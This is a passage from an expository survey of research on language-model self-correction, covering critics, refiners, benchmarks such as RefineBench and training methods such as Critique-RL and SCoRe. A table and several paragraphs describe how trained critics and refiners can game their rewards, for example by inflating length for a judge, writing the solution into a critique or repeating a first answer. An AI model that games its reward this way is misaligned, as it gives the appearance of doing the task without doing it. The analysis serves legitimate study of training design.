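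When GPT-3.5 tried to correct itself without the answer key, it lost almost half its score on the same CommonSenseQA questions. Huang and colleagues point out that the wrong options in this test are usually somewhat relevant, so asking the model to find problems can push it towards one of them. A more neutral prompt, which asked the model only to verify its answer and explain, lowered GPT-4-Turbo's GSM8K score slightly, from 91.5 to 91.0 percent, but lowered Llama-2's from 62.0 to 41.5 percent. None of the three prompts the researchers tried raised either model's score on GSM8K or CommonSenseQA.

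The researchers also tested debate, in which several copies of a model criticise each other's answers. After two rounds, three copies of GPT-3.5 had produced nine responses and reached 83.0 percent accuracy on GSM8K. A majority vote among nine independent answers was more accurate, at 88.2 percent.

Huang and colleagues also measured how much the unclear first prompt had affected Self-Refine's test with required words. When the prompt stated the requirement clearly, one model call covered 81.8 percent of the words, compared with 67.0 percent after the seven calls of the original loop. Running the original feedback loop on these drafts lowered coverage to 75.1 percent.

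These experiments remove most of the earlier evidence that language models can self-correct their reasoning. They do not establish the general claim in the paper's title, that language models cannot do this yet, because they tested only prompts on models from 2023 and earlier.

### Finding a mistake and fixing it

Huang and colleagues attribute the losses to models' inability to judge their own reasoning. Scores from the whole loop can't prove this, because a bad refiner could produce the same losses. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues therefore tested finding errors and correcting them separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023).

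The BIG-Bench Mistake dataset contains 2,186 step-by-step solutions by PaLM 2, a Google model, to five kinds of puzzle: sorting words alphabetically, tracking objects as people swap them, logical deduction, arithmetic, and closing brackets in the right order. Human annotators marked the first wrong step in each solution, except in the bracket puzzles, where a program did most of the marking. The annotators needed no special expertise and agreed almost perfectly.

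One puzzle is to sort the words "hypochlorite", "ponderosa", "phone" and "credulity". The fourth step of the solution leaves out "hypochlorite", but the last step puts it back, and the final order is correct. A critic that flags the fourth step has found a real mistake, but it would be wrong to conclude that the answer is incorrect.

Five models tried to identify the first wrong step or state that there was none. GPT-4 did best, answering correctly 52.9 percent of the time. It was judging PaLM 2's work, so bias toward its own text cannot explain its errors.

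GPT-4 reached that score by answering yes or no for each step. It scored 39.8 percent when it read the whole solution and named a step directly, and 43.4 percent when it reasoned at length about each step. More checking does not always help, because each check can raise a false alarm. If a critic wrongly rejects 5 percent of sound steps, independently, it will reject a sound ten-step solution with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. Tyen and colleagues found that models became worse at recognising error-free solutions as the checks grew more elaborate. Their collection partly masks this problem because, for most of the puzzles, 85 percent of the solutions had wrong answers, which favours a critic that readily reports errors.

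To test correction alone, researchers gave PaLM 2 the true location of the first mistake. The system kept the earlier steps and sampled replacements for the faulty step, up to eight, until one differed from the original. PaLM 2 then completed the solution from there. As a control, they repeated the procedure from a random step.

| Puzzle | Wrong answers fixed, true location (%) | Wrong answers fixed, random location (%) | Right answers spoiled, true location (%) |
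|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 23.5 | 11.8 | 11.1 |
| Tracking objects | 43.9 | 20.4 | 6.7 |
| Logical deduction | 36.9 | 21.6 | 11.4 |
| Arithmetic | 18.0 | 10.6 | 0.0 |
| Brackets | 18.1 | 5.2 | 6.8 |

Giving the model the true location of a mistake fixed far more answers than giving it a random location, so knowing where the mistake is clearly helps. Tyen and colleagues conclude that finding mistakes is the main bottleneck and that models' ability to correct them is robust. "Robust" is too strong, since between 56 and 82 percent of the wrong answers stayed wrong even with the true location. But the model received no explanation of the mistake and only had to write a different step, so a proper critique might have helped it more.

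A critic does not need to be perfect for this method to work. In simulations that varied how accurately the critic located mistakes, the gains outweighed the losses on most puzzles once accuracy reached about 60 to 70 percent. The researchers also trained a small model to find mistakes, each time using four kinds of puzzle for training and the fifth for testing. It beat the prompted PaLM 2 on four of the five, but its accuracy ranged from 6.0 to 37.7 percent, well below the level needed in the simulations.

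*LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) found that models had trouble locating the first error in a student's faulty solution even when they were also given the reference solution.

### Which experiments count

Kamoi and colleagues argue that much of the dispute comes from papers that ask different questions without making this clear. They distinguish three:

- Can a model improve its best possible first answer using only its own abilities?
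- Can it improve that answer with outside information?
- Is the final answer better than other methods would produce?

An experiment with a weak first draft can still answer the third question, but only if it compares the loop with strong alternatives. Kamoi and colleagues require these alternatives to use a similar amount of computation. For instance, a loop that makes five model calls could be compared with a majority vote among five answers. For the first two questions, the first prompt has to be as good as the later ones. They found that some of Self-Refine's first prompts contained worked examples with the wrong target labels, while the refinement prompts had the right ones.

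Researchers who fine-tune a critic should fine-tune the generator as far as the same resources allow. Otherwise the experiment compares a trained system with an untrained one. Kamoi and colleagues also recommend measuring the critic directly, for example by its accuracy in detecting errors, instead of relying only on the score after revision.

By these standards, the survey found no major work up to 2024 in which prompting a model for feedback on its own output had worked on general tasks. It allows exceptions for tasks where checking is unusually easy. If the task is to name politicians born in New York, the model can check each name by asking itself where that person was born. Each question is simpler than the original task, and a mistake about one name does not affect the others. Outside these cases, the survey found that self-correction works when reliable tools or documents are available,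 or after large-scale training, which often takes more than 100,000 examples of feedback.

### RefineBench: told and untold

Most of this evidence comes from mathematics, puzzles and code, and from models that did not reason at length before answering. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models, including many reasoning models, on 1,000 problems from 11 fields. The problems include law essays from the California bar exam and humanities questions from Korean universities. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no items, and GPT-4.1 judges whether a response meets each item.

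A response passes only if it meets every item, which is a strict standard. If a response had an independent 0.9 probability of meeting each of ten items, it would pass only about 35 percent of the time.

The models had five turns, counting the first answer. In one condition they received no feedback and decided for themselves whether to continue. In the other, they learned after each turn which items they had missed. The table gives the percentage of responses that passed:

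| Model | First turn | Fifth turn, unaided | Fifth turn, told the missed items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 94.7 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | 79.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.4 | 21.8 | 95.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22.9 | 25.5 | 88.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | 98.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1 | 7.9 | 91.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4 | 1.0 | 30.1 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest average unaided gain of the 34 models, 2.6 points. Reasoning models did slightly better than others, but most models stopped after three or four turns with their responses still incomplete. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was 69.7 percent shorter after the first turn, and it mostly confirmed what the model had already written. Gains varied somewhat between fields. On law questions, Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points unaided and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5.0.

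The difference between the last two columns is partly due to the checklist, which contains information about what the examiners wanted, so it is weaker evidence than it looks that models can revise but cannot find their errors. Lee and colleagues measured this effect by giving models the complete checklist without marking which items they had missed. Gemini 2.5 Pro then reached 75.8 percent. Knowing the criteria accounted for 44.5 points of the difference, and knowing which ones the response had failed accounted for the other 18.9. Under Kamoi and colleagues' rules, a fair comparison would also give the model the checklist for its first answer, which might then score much higher than 29.5 percent.

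In another condition, the feedback covered only half of the items. Models fixed most of those and few of the rest, so feedback on one fault did not prompt a search for others.

The strongest models in this test date from 2025, and the evidence for newer ones is mixed. The gains that Stav and colleagues reported were on tasks where answers are easy to check, which agrees with the exceptions in Kamoi's survey. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write* (2026) is a case study in which six frontier models misjudged the age of an answer's author and then explained their errors. A model's explanation sometimes conflicted with its accuracy and confidence in other sessions, so a plausible diagnosis is weak evidence that the model has found the cause.

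### Training a critic on human critiques

If a prompted model is a poor critic, researchers can train a better one. OpenAI's *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* fine-tuned models on critiques that people had written of model-generated summaries. With help from the trained critic, people found about 50 percent more flaws in summaries than alone. Larger models were also better at criticising their own summaries, even though the flaws in those summaries were less obvious.

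Imitation has a weakness, because the critique task always asks for a flaw. A model trained on it will produce a fluent complaint about a perfect summary. The researchers dealt with this by taking the probabilities of "yes" and "no" on the detection task and computing

P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

A system can ask for a critique only when this score is high. A similar score for helpfulness can filter out bad critiques afterwards.

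The team also compared how well models judged answers with how well they criticised them. They found no clear sign that critiques were catching up with judgements as models grew. So a model may give a flawed summary a low score but fail to describe the flaw.

### Rewarding a critic for the revision

Human critiques are expensive, and it is hard to say what makes one good. Most later work instead rewards the critic for the quality of the refiner's revised output. *RL4F* (Akyürek et al., 2023) used reinforcement learning to train a small critic to raise the final score of GPT-3, a model more than 200 times its size, while keeping GPT-3's weights fixed.

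Xie and colleagues first train the critic to imitate example critiques. They run each draft program and give the model that writes these critiques a hint based on the result. If the program passes, the hint is to praise it briefly. If it fails completely, the hint is to suggest starting again, and if it fails in part, the hint gives the exact error and test case. For training, they remove the hints and fine-tune the critic on the critiques.

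This first stage improved the critic's verdicts but not the programs. In the CodeContests comparison, the critic's comments repaired 3.52 percent of programs and broke 3.03 percent. In the second stage, the critic earned a reward whenever the revised program passed its tests, and the share of broken programs fell to 0.85 percent. Over repeated rounds, the trained critic also raised the success rate of GPT-4o, a stronger generator than the one it had trained with, by a relative 23.5 percent.

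Many tasks have no tests that can check an answer. For these, *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) uses a judge's preferences to train the critic. The refiner writes several revisions for each critique, and the critic is rewarded according to how often the judge prefers those revisions to the first answer.

Each of these methods encourages something slightly different from good criticism:

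| What earns credit | Example | What it encourages | How a critic could exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resembling a human critique | *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* | comments of the kind people write | complain fluently about a sound draft |
| A revision that scores well against a reference text | Akyürek and colleagues | revisions close to the reference | suggest likely words from the reference, whatever the draft's faults |
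| A revision that passes tests | Xie and colleagues | comments that lead to working programs | write the program into the comment, or aim only at what the tests cover |
| A revision that a judge prefers | *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* | changes the judge likes | ask for whatever the judge overvalues, such as length |

The second row applies to summaries and action plans, for which RL4F used ROUGE, a measure of shared words, as the reward. Kamoi and colleagues consider this suboptimal. A further difficulty with the third row is that a critic can solve the problem itself and put the solution in its comment. The revision then improves, but the critic has acted as a second generator.

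### Timid critics and aggressive critics

A reward based on the revision can also distort the critic's verdicts. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) showed this by training a 3-billion-parameter critic on GSM8K with three different rewards. The refiner had already learned to follow critiques faithfully, and its weights were fixed.

The first reward is 1 if the revised answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second subtracts the first draft's score on the same scale, so it is 1 when the revision corrects a wrong draft and −1 when it spoils a right one. For any given draft, the two rewards rank all critiques in the same order, because the critic cannot influence a draft that already exists.

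The third reward is 1 for turning a wrong draft into a right answer, 0.2 for leaving a right draft right, and 0 otherwise. It makes objections more attractive. Suppose that an objection repairs a wrong draft 30 percent of the time and spoils a right one 50 percent of the time, and let q be the probability that the draft is wrong. Under the first reward, objecting pays if

0.3q > 0.5(1 − q), or q > 0.625

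Under the third, a spoiled answer costs only 0.2, so objecting pays if

0.3q > 0.2 × 0.5(1 − q), or q > 0.25

A critic with the third reward should therefore object to many drafts that are probably right.

Xi and colleagues observed much the same pattern. With the first two rewards, the critics became conservative, spoiling fewer right answers but hardly getting better at repairing wrong ones. With the third reward, the critic repaired more wrong answers but continued to spoil right ones. In every case the critic got better at judging one kind of draft, right or wrong, and worse at judging the other. The first reward has the correct threshold in theory, but a critic can get much of it by approving nearly everything, without learning to tell right answers from wrong ones.

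Their solution is to train detection first. In stage one, the critic receives a reward of 1 if its verdict on the draft is correct and 0 if not. This reward alone would be easy to exploit too, because the critic could attach useless advice to an accurate verdict. Stage two therefore rewards the critic when the revised answer is correct, adds 0.2 for a correct verdict, and penalises the critic for moving too far from its behaviour at the end of stage one.

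On MATH, a set of competition problems, Qwen2.5-7B solved 45.7 percent without a critic, 53.9 percent with a critic trained by the method of Xie and colleagues, and 58.4 percent with the two-stage critic. The verdicts of the Xie critic were right 71.4 percent of the time, compared with 85.2 percent for the two-stage critic. For the smaller model, leaving out either stage lowered the final score. Better detection also seems to improve the advice, since the two-stage critic still did better when an answer key supplied the verdicts for all the critics.

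The loop also did better than a majority vote over independent answers produced with the same effort. This is not quite the comparison that Kamoi and colleagues ask for, because the critic went through two stages of reinforcement learning on problems with known answers, while the generator had only supervised fine-tuning. Training the generator in the same way might have produced some of the gain.

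*RefCritic* (2025) likewise combines a reward for the verdict with one for the revision, and reports that its critic learned to identify the faulty step although its training data had no labels for individual steps. *ReCrit* (2026) sets separate rewards for answers that go from right to right, right to wrong, wrong to right and wrong to wrong. It applies the training mainly to what the model writes after receiving feedback, so the model learns when to change its answer and when to keep it.

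## The refiner: whether a model can act on what it is told

A refiner has to make the changes a draft needs, keep what was already right, and resist wrong advice. Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) give an example of all three in *Refining Over Resampling*. A geometry problem leads to a triangle with two equal sides and a 124-degree angle between them, so the angle the problem asks for is 28 degrees. A small mathematics model reached 28 by misusing a theorem about exterior angles. As critic, the same model reported a mistake but misidentified it, and proposed the equation 124 + x + 90 = 180, which would make the angle −34 degrees. As refiner, it dropped the theorem, ignored the equation and wrote a new argument that also reached 28.

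Bilal and colleagues present this as a successful correction. But the new argument still confuses two of the triangle's angles, so the model may have returned to a number it favoured without judging the advice. When the advice is bad, a refiner that ignores all advice produces the same text as one that rejects only bad advice.

They differ when the advice is good, which is why there is a trade-off between obedience and resistance. Suppose again that the critic objects to 8 wrong drafts and 9 right ones, and that a refiner that follows an objection repairs a wrong draft half the time and always spoils a right one. If it follows every objection, it repairs 4 drafts and spoils 9. If it ignores half of the objections at random, it repairs 2 and spoils 4.5 on average, so stubbornness halves both the benefit and the damage. To do better, the refiner must follow good objections more often than bad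 ones, which requires it to judge the draft itself, although that was meant to be the critic's job.

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning*, report an extreme case of bad advice. They asked GPT-4 to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points share a colour. When they tested GPT-4 separately as a critic, it rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings. GPT-4 solved 16 percent of the problems at the first attempt but only 2 percent after up to 15 rounds of its own criticism, so a refiner that ignored this critic would have done better.

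### Nineteen models with perfect feedback

An experimenter can remove the conflict by making the feedback always right. Obedience is then the best policy, and the critic is no longer to blame for a failed revision. Jiang and colleagues did this in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, where programs list every violation that remains in a draft. The tasks impose three kinds of constraint, with 480 cases of each:

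- Exact-length tasks ask for a text of a given number of words, from 10 to 500, that keeps three to five given words or phrases.
- Lexical tasks require certain words to appear, to stand at a given position, or to end a given sentence.
- Compositional tasks fix the number of sentences and either forbid certain words or limit the length of each sentence.

Each lexical and compositional task comes with a human-written text that meets all its requirements, so the tasks are possible. Each of the 19 models wrote a first draft and could then revise it up to eight times, with all its earlier drafts in the prompt.

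The table covers eight of the models. Each cell gives the percentage of tasks the model solved with its first draft, then the percentage after all revisions.

| Model | Exact length | Lexical | Compositional | Final mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2 → 99.6 | 71.9 → 99.8 | 96.5 → 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3 → 99.0 | 52.9 → 98.8 | 98.5 → 99.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.7 → 96.2 | 51.3 → 82.3 | 96.9 → 99.8 | 92.8 |
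| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5 → 79.4 | 33.3 → 50.8 | 71.3 → 97.3 | 75.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.3 → 88.1 | 16.0 → 42.9 | 56.9 → 86.7 | 72.6 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 2.9 → 43.0 | 47.3 → 65.4 | 91.9 → 98.5 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.8 → 30.0 | 24.6 → 40.2 | 75.0 → 97.9 | 56.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.2 → 1.5 | 22.7 → 24.2 | 26.0 → 26.5 | 17.4 |

The final mean scores range from 17.4 to 99.8 percent, but they depend on both the generator and the refiner. Claude Opus 5 solved 98.5 percent of the compositional tasks before any revision, so its refiner had almost nothing to correct there. Qwen3 1.7B averaged 16.3 percent on its first drafts, so eight revisions with perfect feedback added about one point.

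Tasks that require an exact length are the best test of the refiner, because no model solved more than 7.3 percent of them at the first attempt. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was told exactly how many words to add or remove, and its success rate was 32.4 percent after one revision, 63.0 percent after two and 84.3 percent after three.

Model size is a poor predictor of the results. Llama 3.1 8B had a higher mean than Llama 3.1 70B. Skill with one kind of constraint also does not carry over to another. Llama 3.1 70B was 45.1 points ahead of Qwen3.7 Plus on exact length but 22.5 points behind it on lexical tasks.

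More revisions would have fixed few of the failures. Jiang and colleagues took 144 runs from six of the smaller models, all of which had failed after eight revisions, and let the runs continue to revision 32. Twelve succeeded, ten of them from Llama 3.1 8B, and 19 filled the model's context window.

### The same draft in different hands

A model might finish badly only because it started badly. Jiang and colleagues tested this on 240 exact-length tasks by giving identical drafts to different refiners. They paired Llama 3.1 8B with three other models, and in each pair both models revised both sets of first drafts. These are the percentages of tasks solved:

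| Other model | Llama's drafts, revised by Llama | Llama's drafts, revised by the other model | Other model's drafts, revised by Llama | Other model's drafts, revised by itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 76.2 | 17.1 | 84.6 | 15.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 76.2 | 33.8 | 81.2 | 25.4 |
| GLM-4 9B | 76.2 | 12.9 | 85.4 | 8.3 |

Llama led by 42.5 to 77.1 points no matter which model had written the draft. It did slightly better with the other models' drafts than with its own, but the source of the draft made no statistically significant difference, so the gap comes from the refiner.

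To find out what the refiners do with a request, the researchers kept the draft fixed and changed only the target length. If the draft has W(yₜ) words and the target is N, the requested change c and the actual change a are

c = N − W(yₜ)

a = W(yₜ₊₁) − W(yₜ)

If a draft has 112 words and the target is 100, c is −12. A refiner that removes 5 words leaves the text 7 words too long. One that removes 30 edits in the right direction but leaves the text 18 words too short, which is further from the target than the original draft.

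Ten models were asked to add or remove 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 words. Plotting each model's median change (a) against the requested change (c) gives a curve, which would be the straight line a = c for a perfect refiner. Gemma 2 9B stayed fairly close to this line. Qwen3 32B tended to remove more words than requested and add fewer. For Qwen3 30B-A3B, the median change was zero for every request between removing 10 words and adding 20. The curves from 24 texts closely matched those from 48 new texts, so the patterns are stable across texts.

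Two models of about the same size show how caution can hurt a refiner's results. On the new texts, Llama 3.1 8B changed the length in the right direction 90.1 percent of the time, and Qwen3 8B did so 47.4 percent of the time. Qwen left the length unchanged in 49.8 percent of cases, compared with 5.8 percent for Llama. Llama made the error larger in 21.1 percent of cases and Qwen in 14.2 percent, so Qwen was better at avoiding harm. But over eight revisions, Llama solved 79.4 percent of the exact-length tasks and Qwen solved only 9.6 percent. Changing the text more often helps in this experiment because the next report always reveals a bad edit and the model can try again.

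How well a model makes single edits doesn't fully explain how many tasks it solves. Gemma's curve lay near the ideal line, yet Gemma solved only 29.6 percent of the tasks, probably because a task counts as solved only if the length is exactly right. The curves also predicted edits in ordinary runs poorly. Using a separate curve for each model reduced the average prediction error by 11.0 percent compared with one curve for all, but for six of the nine models in this test, predicting no change in length would have been more accurate.

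### Repeated drafts and the weight of history

In most failed runs, the model repeated one of its earlier drafts character for character. This happened in 84.8 percent of failed exact-length runs, 78.7 percent of failed lexical runs and 90.2 percent of failed compositional runs. The last three drafts were identical in roughly half of the lexical and exact-length failures and 71.2 percent of the compositional ones, even though a new report had followed each of the first two of these drafts.

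A run that has started to repeat itself seldom recovers. Jiang and colleagues studied exact-length runs still unsolved after four revisions, adjusting for the current error, the model and several other factors. The odds of success in the next four revisions were about 0.047 times as high for a run made up entirely of repeats as for one with none. If a run with no repeats had a 50 percent chance of success, a run made up entirely of repeats would have a chance of about 4.5 percent. This does not prove that repetition causes failure, because a model that cannot produce a better answer would both repeat itself and fail.

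The history in the prompt might cause some of the repetition, since it fills up with copies of the rejected draft. To test this, the researchers took runs that had begun to repeat and continued each one twice, once with the whole dialogue and once with only the task, the current draft and the current report.

On exact-length tasks, removing the history increased how often the next draft was new by 42.2 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and 49.2 for GLM-4 9B. It also increased how often the edits went in the right direction, by 32.5 and 25.0 points. Final success rose far less, from 9 to 18 of 83 runs for Llama and from 4 to 10 of 120 for GLM. In a smaller test on the other tasks, GLM's next draft was new in 10.0 percent of runs with the full history, 51.7 percent with only the last exchange and 66.7 percent with no history, but final success never exceeded 5.0 percent.

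Removing the history can also reduce the share of new drafts. Across nine combinations of model and task, the effect ranged from +36.0 to −60.6 points. The reductions occur partly because these models always chose the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same text. If the first revision y₁ is a copy of y₀, deleting the history recreates the prompt that produced the copy, and the model writes it again. When Jiang and colleagues excluded such cases, some of the negative effects became positive.

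### From word counts to open-ended writing

These experiments test only whether a refiner follows good advice. The reports never contain bad advice, so the experiments don't test whether the refiner would reject it. They also don't test whether it would leave a good draft alone, since the loop ends at the first success. On an essay or a business plan, the critic may be wrong, the list of faults is never complete, and there is no program to check whether the work is finished. The near-perfect scores of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 therefore don't predict their performance on such tasks, and Jiang and colleagues exclude subjective goals and incomplete feedback from their conclusions.

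The low scores do not directly measure how well a model acts on feedback either. Counting words is difficult for a model that writes in tokens, and a model that cannot remove exactly 12 words might still respond well to a request for a livelier opening.

Meeting the requirements also doesn't guarantee good writing. The researchers used another model to estimate how much neighbouring sentences contradict each other. When success also required no increase in contradiction, Llama 3.1 70B's success rate at matching the exact length fell from 88.1 to 42.1 percent. This test is strict, because even the smallest increase counts as a failure, but the result suggests that the model often made the text less coherent in getting it to the right length.

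One negative result does carry over. A model can receive a correct and complete diagnosis and still produce a poor revision. *FEEDBACK FRICTION* found the same with written advice on reasoning problems. When a loop fails on an open-ended task, a better critic may not be enough to fix it.

### Revising or starting again

If a refiner keeps returning to drafts that have already failed, it might be better to discard the draft and ask for a new one. Stechly and colleagues compared the two approaches with GPT-4 on 100 problems from each of four tasks: graph colouring, the Game of 24, Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld. In Blocksworld, the model plans a series of moves to rearrange stacked blocks. Mystery Blocksworld disguises the same kind of problem by renaming the objects and actions.

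A program checked every answer, so the verdicts were always right. In the revision loop, GPT-4 had up to 15 rounds, and its prompt contained all its earlier answers and the feedback on them. The feedback stated only that the answer was wrong, or described the first error (for example, that points 1 and 3 are connected but both red), or listed every error. In the alternative, GPT-4 received the original prompt again and again, with no record of earlier attempts, until the program accepted an answer or the attempts ran out. The table gives the percentage of problems solved:

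| Task | First answer | Verdict only | First error | All errors | 15 fresh answers | 25 fresh answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 36 | 38 | – | 28 | 42 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 38 | 37 | 34 | 40 | 44 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 60 | 87 | 83 | 68 | 72 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 9 | 14 |

Stechly and colleagues conclude that the gains come largely from having enough guesses and a sound verifier, and that the content of the feedback matters little. This seems right for three of the tasks, where the results differ by only a few points, which means little with 100 problems. Blocksworld is an exception that they discuss too briefly. The model solved 87 percent of those problems when the feedback named the first error, compared with 60 percent when it was told only whether the plan was correct and 72 percent with 25 fresh answers. This is possibly because every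 move before the first impossible one can be carried out, so the refiner can keep the opening of the plan. In a colouring problem, changing one colour in the network may create a new conflict elsewhere.

Fresh answers also take less compute. The prompt for the fifteenth attempt at revision contains 14 earlier answers, and over all 15 attempts the model reads 105 earlier answers, counting repeats, along with the feedback. A model that starts again each time reads none, so 25 fresh answers may take less compute than 15 revisions.

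With 15 answers per problem, repeated guessing solved 28 percent of the Game of 24 problems. It would have solved about 54 percent (1 − 0.95¹⁵) if every answer had an independent 5 percent chance of being right, but some problems are easy for the model and others are almost always beyond it. Repeated guessing also depends on the verifier to pick out the right answer. When the most common of the 15 answers was chosen instead, GPT-4 solved 6, 14, 42 and 4 percent of the problems in the four tasks, about the same as with one answer.

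Bilal and colleagues compare revision with resampling on mathematics problems where no such verifier is available. Their model writes eight solutions independently. Each solution then goes through four rounds, and in each round the model continues or rewrites the solution, criticises it and corrects it. A vote among the eight final answers decides. The alternatives are a vote among the eight original answers, and a choice among them by a reward model with 32 billion weights. The table gives average accuracy in percent over five collections of problems:

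| Model | Vote among 8 answers | Reward model picks from 8 | Vote among 8 refined answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.0 | 42.2 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13.2 | 15.0 | 25.7 |
| Ministral-8B | 22.0 | 25.2 | 29.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5 | 23.3 | 24.9 |

Refinement comes out ahead for all four models, but the refined vote takes 8 + 8 × 4 × 3 = 104 calls to the model, while the ordinary vote takes 8. A fairer comparison would be with a vote among many more fresh answers, which Bilal and colleagues acknowledge they did not test. They argue that extra answers would add little because the model keeps repeating itself. When they grouped solutions to AIME 2024 problems by similarity of wording, 2 solutions formed about 1.2 groups on average and 32 formed only about 2.5. But similarly worded solutions can reach different answers, and a larger vote can help without any new ideas if the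 right answer is slightly more common than each wrong one. The experiment therefore shows that refinement is a productive use of extra computation, but does not establish the preference in the paper's title.

The researchers also ran the method without the critic, giving the corrector only the solution. On MATH500, the smallest model scored 29.4 percent with an ordinary vote, 55.6 percent with refinement but no critic, and 58.0 percent with the critic, so nearly all of its improvement came from rewriting without a written critique. A jump that large may also have a simple cause, such as first answers that were incomplete or in the wrong form. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the three scores were 79.0, 80.4 and 81.6 percent.

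Bilal and colleagues infer that the critique helps by supplying useful feedback, not merely by using more tokens. Their test can't separate these explanations, because removing the critic also removed 32 of the 104 calls. On each of the two 30-problem AIME collections, the system solved at most two more problems with the critic than without it.

Single revisions were unreliable, and for some models and rounds they spoiled more answers than they fixed, though the vote hid this. In the triangle problem, five of the eight final answers were right. A sixth answer had been right after the second and third rounds but was changed to 112 degrees in the fourth.

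### A corrector that learns from pairs of drafts

The refiners described so far followed prompts. Welleck and colleagues trained a separate model for the role, the corrector that usually works without a written critique. No one had a collection of drafts with ideal revisions, so they built one from the generator's own output:

1. The generator writes several drafts for each task, and a scoring function Q rates them. For a program that solves a word problem, Q is 1 if the program returns the right answer and 0 otherwise.
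2. Each draft y is paired with every better draft y′ for the same task, so that Q(y′) > Q(y).
3. Training selects pairs at random and teaches the corrector to write y′ when it receives the task and y.
4. The corrector revises drafts from the collection, its revisions join the collection, and the process repeats.

The chance of selecting a particular y′ for a given y is proportional to

exp(α × (Q(y′) − Q(y)) + β × s(y, y′))

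where s measures how similar the two drafts are. A larger α favours big improvements, and a larger β favours small edits. In the dog-grooming problem, one better program might only add the missing division by 60, and another might start from scratch. Both have Q = 1. If their similarities to the draft are 0.9 and 0.3, and β is 5, training selects the small edit e³, or about 20, times as often. The similarity term is meant to teach the corrector to keep what was right.

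The corrector and the generator were both versions of GPT-Neo, a small open model with 1.3 billion weights. The table gives the percentage of word problems solved with one revision:

| Problems | First drafts | After revising every draft | After revising only wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 60.0 | 98.3 | 99.2 |
| Four arithmetic collections | 49.0 | 73.5 | 78.2 |
| GSM8K | 8.6 | 21.3 | 24.2 |

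The last column uses the answer key to revise only the wrong drafts. The corrector always makes the same revision to the same draft, so the gap between this column and the one before it consists of right drafts that the corrector made wrong. On GSM8K the gap is about 3 points, and only 8.6 percent of the first drafts were right, so this happened to roughly a third of them. The reason is that the corrector was trained only on pairs that end in a better draft, never on examples of leaving a right answer unchanged.

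Written feedback seems to help mainly by keeping the corrector from spoiling right drafts. In a further test on the four arithmetic collections, with five rounds of revision, GPT-3 commented on each program with access to a correct solution, and wrote only "Correct" when the program was right. Feedback raised accuracy from 74.3 to 81.8 percent when the corrector revised every draft, but only from 79.8 to 82.4 percent when it used the answer key to revise only the wrong ones. About two thirds of the benefit therefore disappears when the corrector leaves right drafts alone.

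Welleck and colleagues also removed parts of the training method. Without the rule that y′ must be better than y, the score on the four collections fell from 78.2 to 62.4 percent. Choosing pairs without the formula lowered the score by only one point, so the preference for similar drafts did little for accuracy here. Leaving out the corrector's own revisions lowered the GSM8K score from 24.0 to 17.6 percent.

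A refiner trained in this way can be much smaller than the generator. With no further training, the corrector raised the GSM8K accuracy of an instruction-following version of GPT-3, a model more than 100 times its size, from 36.8 to 45.0 percent. In this test it revised only the wrong drafts, so it could not make any correct ones wrong.

### SCoRe and the temptation to change nothing

Reinforcement learning can train one model to write an answer and then improve it. The obvious method is to have the model answer twice, with a request to review its work in between, and to reward right answers. But the model can earn that reward without learning to revise, by writing the best first answer it can and then repeating it. On the training problems this works as well as real correction, and it is simpler to learn.

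*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) introduced SCoRe, which uses two training stages to keep a model from improving its first answer instead of learning to revise it. In the first stage, only the second answer earns a reward, and a penalty keeps the first answers close to those of the original model. The model can therefore raise its reward only by revising.

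In the second stage, the model trains on both answers. With r₀ and r₁ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the second answer earns

r₁ + λ(r₁ − r₀)

If λ is 2, the reward is 3 for correcting a wrong answer, 1 for keeping a right one, 0 for leaving a wrong one wrong, and −2 for spoiling a right one. As with the rewards that Xi and colleagues compared, subtracting the first score doesn't change the ranking of revisions to a given answer. But the difference between a right and a wrong revision is 1 + λ instead of 1, so the revision carries more weight in training than the first answer does.

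On MATH, the trained model's second answers were 4.4 points more accurate than its first, without outside feedback. It corrected 14.5 percent of its wrong answers, up from 9.5 percent before training, while the rate at which it changed right answers to wrong ones fell from 15.8 to 1.4 percent. Most of the improvement thus came from leaving right answers alone, though the higher correction rate shows that the model had not just learned to repeat itself. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems that the training did not include, its second answers were 12.2 points more accurate than its first.

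Kumar and colleagues also tried ordinary fine-tuning on pairs of worse and better answers, a method close to that of Welleck and colleagues. It did nearly as well as SCoRe at repairing a fixed set of faulty programs. When the model had to correct its own programs, however, the fine-tuned version did worse than the original model. The researchers' explanation is that a fixed set of pairs teaches a model to repair the errors in that set, but training also changes the errors the model makes. SCoRe keeps generating new answers from the current model and learns from those. The corrector did worse on GSM8K without its own revisions, which fits this explanation.

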